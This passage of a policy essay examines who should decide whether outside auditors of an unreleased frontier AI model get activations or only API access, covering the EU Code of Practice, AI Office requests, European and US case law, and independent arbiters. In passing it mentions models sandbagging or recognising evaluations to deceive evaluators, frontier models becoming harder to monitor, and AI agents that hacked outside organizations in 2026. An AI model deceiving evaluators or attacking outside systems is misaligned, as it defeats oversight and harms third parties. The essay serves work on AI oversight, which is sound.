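The developer and the auditor both have reasons to make the wrong decision about disclosure, even if they agree on the facts. The developer might bear all 20 units of the disclosure cost but only a tenth of the loss from a dangerous model, since most of the harm would fall on other people. If the API test missed 60 per cent of dangerous models, the activations would be worth 40 units to society but only 4 to the developer, so the developer would refuse to share them. An auditor who bore none of the disclosure cost would ask for the activations however little they improved the test.

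The auditor writes the test prompts, so the activations don't have to contain anyone's personal data. The dispute is mostly about trade secrets and security, and the GDPR would rarely settle it.

| Decider | What it knows best | What could bias it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, and what access would expose | It bears most of the cost of disclosure | A regulator with legal powers, or otherwise nobody |
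| Auditor | Its own tests and their weaknesses | Disclosure costs it little, but it may fear losing a client | The developer, by refusing |
| Regulator | What several developers have told it | Fear of blame for a missed danger, and a shortage of staff | The courts |
| Court | The law and both sides' arguments | Little, though it may defer to a regulator on technical questions | A higher court |
| Independent arbiter | Whatever its members are expert in | Dependence on whoever appoints or pays it | Whoever the contract or law allows |

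### When the developer decides

In most private evaluations, the developer decides what the auditor needs, because the auditor gets only what the contract provides. The developer knows best what the model's activations would reveal about its design and how much work providing them would take. It knows less about the auditor's methods, particularly if the auditor keeps them secret to protect the test.

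A developer's decisions can also change quickly. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AISI before the model's release, and that only a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Nobody outside the company could have reversed either decision. She accepts that Anthropic may have made both in good faith, but objects to relying on good faith in place of regulators.

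Under a purely voluntary agreement, the auditor in the example gets only API access. It can decline the job or publish a statement of what it could not test. A developer that wants a credible audit has some reason to avoid either outcome, but less if another evaluator will accept API access without complaint.

### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* somewhat limits the developer's discretion. The European Commission describes its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as relevant only to the small number of companies whose models have systemic risk. A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

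The Code requires signatories to give both their own evaluation teams and independent external evaluators "adequate access" to the model. In a table comparing eight developers' external testing, the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought as examples of such access, but the Code requires access to these only "as appropriate".

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. The Code therefore has its own necessity test, but unlike data minimization, this test sets the least a company must provide and does not forbid it to provide more. The company also applies the test itself, at least at first. The Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations also uses the word "appropriate", but the glossary does not govern that regulation.

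An auditor who wanted activations could make two good arguments under the Code. The first is that the Code requires evaluations to use state-of-the-art methods that minimize the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. If the model's written reasoning has become less informative, an API that returns only text may not meet that standard. The second is that the Code applies the same standard of access to internal and external teams. If the developer's own staff used activations to study evaluation awareness, the developer would struggle to explain why an outsider with the same question could not.

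The developer could reply that nobody has shown activations to be necessary. Audit games partly support this, since white-box tools often did no better than well-designed prompts. The developer could also cite the security risks of deeper access, which signatories are supposed to take into account under the Code. But the Code addresses those risks by calling for appropriate security measures during the evaluation, which favours running the auditor's tools on the developer's servers over refusing deeper access altogether.

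A developer could not reject the request just because the auditor was unable to name the failure it was looking for. The Code requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

### The 20-business-day guide

The Code also requires that evaluators have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods, so a company can justify a shorter period for a simple test, and an auditor using a new method can ask for a longer one. Evaluators must also have adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, including help finding faults that might make a model look weaker than it is.

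A developer could formally provide both the time and the activations and still obstruct the audit. If it shared the activations only on the fifteenth day, the auditor would have five days left to build and run tools, which might take three weeks. A useful agreement would state when each kind of access begins.

### When a signatory can do without outside evaluators

The Code lets a company skip external evaluation before release in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no changes that would materially increase the risk.

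This exemption saves effort on minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about whether a model hides its goals, so for misalignment the exemption depends heavily on what the company knows about its own changes to training. An auditor would want to check those changes, but under the exemption there is no auditor to do so.

The second is when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. If every qualified evaluator turned down the job because the developer offered only an API, the developer might claim that it had tried and failed to appoint one. That would be a poor reading of the Code, which tells signatories to interpret their commitments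 in light of the aim of assessing systemic risk, but the developer would be the first to decide whether its claim was valid.

The definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial dependence on the company, so an organization that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying.

### After release

The auditor has a weaker case for getting activations once the model is on the market. To help monitor released models, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code lists an API as one way to provide this access and does not mention activations here. The developer's offer in the example would probably satisfy this rule, as long as the API included a helpful-only version if one existed.

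Companies must publish the criteria they use to choose these evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. One of the rules, a version of data minimization, requires evaluators who come across confidential user data to collect only what is necessary, not pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.

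### What the AI Office learns from a signatory

Under the Code, the European Commission's AI Office can check these decisions. A signatory must send the Office a report by the time it releases a model, describing the access its internal and external evaluators had. If it used no external evaluators, it must explain why. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the signatory must supply more if the Office asks.

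An official can learn from five samples what a test looked like, but little about how often the model failed. If a model misbehaved in 10 per cent of attempts, there would be a 59 per cent chance that five random samples showed no misbehaviour.

The report may also arrive too late to change the evaluation. The company can send it as late as the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. An official who thought the auditor should have received activations could question the company about its next model or start a separate evaluation, but the original auditor would already have finished its work without them.

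Martino Lena argues that the Code sets the steps at which companies must disclose something, but lets them define what is relevant. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where companies make value judgements. Companies would have to explain their choice at each point, but would not have to make a particular one. Refusing to share activations could be one such choice. The auditor would still not get its evidence, but the Office could see, for example, that one company refused activations for every model while its competitors provided them.

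### Auditors and standards bodies

An auditor knows what its tests can detect and what they tend to miss, so it is in a good position to say which tool would help. But its interests could lead it to request too much or too little. A broad request protects it from blame if it fails to catch a dangerous model, and a longer audit may earn it more money. An auditor that depends on repeat business, however, may accept the API to keep the developer happy.

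Common standards could reduce both problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the company, with auditors relying less on the company's word as the level rises. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

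Under such a scheme, before the audit, when neither party knows what the auditor will find, the two would agree on the level of confidence it should provide. At a low level, the auditor might accept the developer's assurance that the API serves the right model, while at a high level it would have to verify this. Agreeing on a level would narrow the dispute over activations but not end it, because several combinations of tools might provide the required confidence.

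The AI Evaluator Forum, which organized the open letter on embedded evaluators, also produced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A minimum is most useful against a developer that shops around for an undemanding evaluator, provided that most evaluators adopt it. The Forum represents the people who would receive the access, so developers have some reason to want a say in the details, though a standard written by developers alone would be biased toward less access.

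Standards work better when they set a procedure than when they list tools. In AuditBench, tools that read activations helped with some planted flaws but not others, and the results may change with the next generation of models. A fixed rule on whether developers must share activations would either expose secrets needlessly in some audits or deny auditors useful evidence in others. A more durable standard would require the auditor to state its question, name its tool and give some evidence that the tool works. The developer would have to reply in writing and explain how its proposed alternative would address the same question.

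Even a good standard binds only those who adopt it, so the developer in the example could still refuse the auditor's request if it had not agreed to one.

### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission can overrule a developer, and in 2026 it began to use its powers. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the Office, writes that they were less simple than the title suggests. The Office also asked companies whose models have systemic risk about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not say which companies received them.

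Other requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which AI agents hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, adds that both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The companies had first decided how much evidence was enough, and the regulator then overrode their decision.

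Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Office can therefore ask a developer what access it gave outside evaluators and why it refused any further access.

The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

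These questions are much narrower than those HeidelbergCement had to answer, and a court could check whether a document was relevant to them. If a company replied that its model's written reasoning no longer gave reliable warning of misbehaviour, the Office would have a specific reason to request other evidence from inside the model, such as its activations.

### Does the regulator have authority over the model?

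The Office's power to overrule a developer depends on whether the AI Act covers the model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the agent incidents, partly because it mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

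Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. This would matter to the dispute over activations because the model in the example is unreleased. If the Act did not apply, the Office could not order the developer to provide access, and the developer could again refuse to offer more than its API. A signatory's commitments under the Code would still apply, since the Code covers a model's development before release, but they are voluntary.

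### A regulator with 36 evaluators

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations has 36 staff. Unlike any single developer, these officials can learn from the answers of several companies. But they know less about any one model than the people who built it, and developers release models often.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarizes, objects that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. Its supporters, including the nonprofit The Future Society and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about evaluation results, and to move from requests for information to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

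The Office's capacity to analyse evidence also affects what it may lawfully request, because evidence that nobody can analyse is hard to call necessary. If the Office had no one able to interpret activations, the developer could reasonably object to providing them. The Office could meet that objection by appointing outside experts, which the Act allows.

The Commission has a good chance of obtaining a model's activations if it has suitable experts and the Act covers the model. The implementing regulation lists inspecting and modifying the system state among the possible kinds of access, and a provider cannot refuse a lawful request by offering an API instead. The Commission would have to explain what it could not learn through the API and show that a less intrusive arrangement, such as running the experts' code on the developer's servers and returning only the results, would not be enough.

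Unlike a private evaluator, the Commission can fine a company that refuses a request. This discourages companies from ignoring the regulator, but it also makes a mistaken request more harmful, since a company may comply with an excessive one rather than risk a fine.

### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI laboratories. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács has also called for an international agreement on developing AI safely.

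Permanent teams would address a basic weakness of written requests, which is that an official has to know what to ask for. An official who worked beside the developer's engineers might learn that they already recorded activations for their own tests, and could then request the relevant recordings without the developer having to build anything new. The team could also see a change in training when it happened, months before a formal report described it.

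The proposal would need many more people. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has six members. Teams of that size at six companies would take all 36 of the AI Office's evaluators and leave nobody in Brussels to compare their findings.

A resident team would also fit awkwardly with the limits on the Commission's powers. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act require the Commission to state a purpose for each request or evaluation, but a resident team would see a great deal in its ordinary work, including employees' messages. The EU could let the team read general technical information freely and require a separate, reasoned request for personal data or copies of secrets. A team that stayed for years might also come to share the company's view of what outsiders need, so its members should probably rotate.

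### European courts and disputed secrets

A court doesn't share the developer's interest in protecting a product or the auditor's interest in finishing an evaluation. It depends on both parties for technical knowledge, but it can require each to respond to the other's evidence.

In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the CJEU ruled on a dispute with a company that wanted to decide for itself what to keep secret. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation of the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets.

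In February 2025 the CJEU held that a company in this position must give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU also said that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, because CK needed to understand how the company had used her data.

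Gauci thinks the ruling implies a wider presumption in favour of transparency that should also apply to regulators' access under the AI Act. This goes further than the judgment, which concerned a person's right under the GDPR to an explanation of a decision about her. A private auditor has no such right to a model's activations. The procedure is a more useful precedent than the result. Whoever decides the dispute sees the claimed secret in full, and its owner does not make the final decision on whether it is a secret. In the dispute over activations, a judge or court-appointed expert could examine a sample before deciding what the auditor would receive.

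### The data room in Meta's case

The General Court of the European Union considered a more elaborate procedure in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20), the dispute over the Commission's search terms. Some of the documents Facebook had to produce contained sensitive personal information unrelated to its business. In October 2020 the court's president suspended the order for such documents until the Commission had arranged a safer way to examine them.

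The Commission then set up a virtual data room, where a small number of its investigators could examine the sensitive documents with the company's lawyers present. The investigators selected the documents they considered relevant, and the lawyers could object before any entered the case file. If the two sides still disagreed, the company could ask a director in the Commission's competition department to decide.

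The person who settled individual disagreements worked for the investigating authority, so the process was closer to a court supervising a regulator's decisions than to a court making them. The process still let Meta object to each document and kept irrelevant personal details out of the file.

A similar room could work for activations. The auditor would analyse them on the developer's servers, and the parties would argue only about what could leave. But if the developer's lawyers or engineers were present, they would learn what the auditor was testing. That matters less in a cartel investigation, because the documents already exist and their contents don't change when the company learns what investigators are looking for. For activations, the developer's representatives would need to see what was leaving the room without seeing the prompts that produced it.

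Delay would also be a problem, as it was for HeidelbergCement. In Meta's case, even the temporary suspension came more than three months after the company applied, far longer than the 20 business days an auditor has. Courts can set principles for later audits and deter unreasonable behaviour, but they will rarely decide what an auditor receives before a particular model is released.

### American subpoenas and the relevance test

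American law gives a regulator more freedom to decide what is relevant. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ban on certain pricing practices. The companies objected that the FTC was searching for violations without grounds to suspect any.

The Supreme Court upheld the order. It held that an agency's inquiry must be within its authority, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The justices compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a violation or merely to be assured that there is none. An agency can therefore check a company it has no reason to suspect, though European competition law makes this much harder.

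The test does not require the agency to choose the least intrusive source of evidence, so a company could not defeat a demand just by showing that API access would have revealed less. A demand can still fail if it is too broad or burdensome, and the FTC generally has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena that a company refuses to obey.

The FTC has begun to subpoena frontier developers. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena is better suited to obtaining a company's records than to testing its model. The FTC could demand activations from a developer's own tests only if the developer had saved them, because activations otherwise exist only while the model is running. The FTC would need some other power, or the company's cooperation, to run new tests.

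Three proposals in Congress would deal with model evaluations more directly, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none is law. They would shift the dispute in different ways:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Hungary has proposed for the EU.
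- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

Prior approval would change the parties' incentives the most. If a regulator could not approve a model without evidence from its activations, the developer would have a commercial reason to provide the activations quickly. The regulator would have less need to prove it was entitled to them, and a developer in a hurry might hand over more than the evaluation required.

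### An independent arbiter

BSA, the software association that opposed access to model weights, has called for an independent arbiter. Casper and colleagues suggested something similar for disputes over research interfaces. An arbiter could have the technical knowledge that most judges lack and could decide in days.

The European Commission's hearing officers in competition cases are a partial model. They are independent of the officials investigating a case, rule on disputes about confidential information and access to the case file, and can extend a company's deadline for answering a request. If a hearing officer decides to disclose information that a company considers confidential, the company can go to the General Court before it is disclosed.

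However, hearing officers do not generally decide whether the Commission needed the information. They are also Commission officials, so a company may doubt their independence. An arbiter for AI audits would need a wider role and more technical expertise. Gauci suggests that regulators use secure facilities and panels of specialists, and that the AI Act's scientific panel could provide technical assessments. But that panel can also prompt an evaluation by warning the Commission about a model, and its members should not then rule on how much access the same evaluation requires.

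An arbiter who looked closely at the dispute over activations might find a better option than either side's proposal. To learn whether the model recognizes the auditor's tests, the auditor could run its own tools on the developer's servers and take away only a score for each prompt, without keeping the activations. The developer would avoid handing over millions of activation values, and the auditor would learn more than it could through the API. The arbiter would have to make sure that the auditor could revise its tools after seeing the first scores.

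The arbiter could not easily determine whether the API test missed more than 40 per cent of dangerous models. Suppose it asked the auditor to find planted flaws in ten models using only the API. If the true miss rate was 60 per cent, the auditor would have a 17 per cent chance of missing four or fewer, which would wrongly suggest that the API was good enough. The arbiter would need nearly 100 models to measure the rate to within ten percentage points. A government institute or standards body could run such experiments in advance on several kinds of flaw and publish the results for arbiters to use.

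If the evidence remained unclear, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. For activations produced by an auditor's own prompts, a private agreement could require the developer to show that its alternative would answer the auditor's question, because the developer knows the model best. For users' conversations, the burden should stay with the auditor. The Commission has less freedom to shift the burden because of the strict necessity test.

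The arbiter's independence would depend on who chose and paid it. There are few frontier developers, so the same ones would appear before it repeatedly. If they chose and paid the arbiter, it might fear losing their business, as an auditor does. A public body could instead appoint arbiters from a list for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on developers. The arbiters could publish the reasons for their decisions without the confidential details, so that later auditors and developers would know what to expect.

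The losing party would need a way to appeal the arbiter's decision. If the arbiter wrongly refused access, the auditor could still run the test later, as long as the developer had not yet released the model. Wrongly granted access would be harder to correct, because a court could order the auditor to delete files but could not make it forget what it had learned. Postponing the release during an appeal would protect both sides' positions, but a private arbiter could order this only if the developer had agreed to it in advance.
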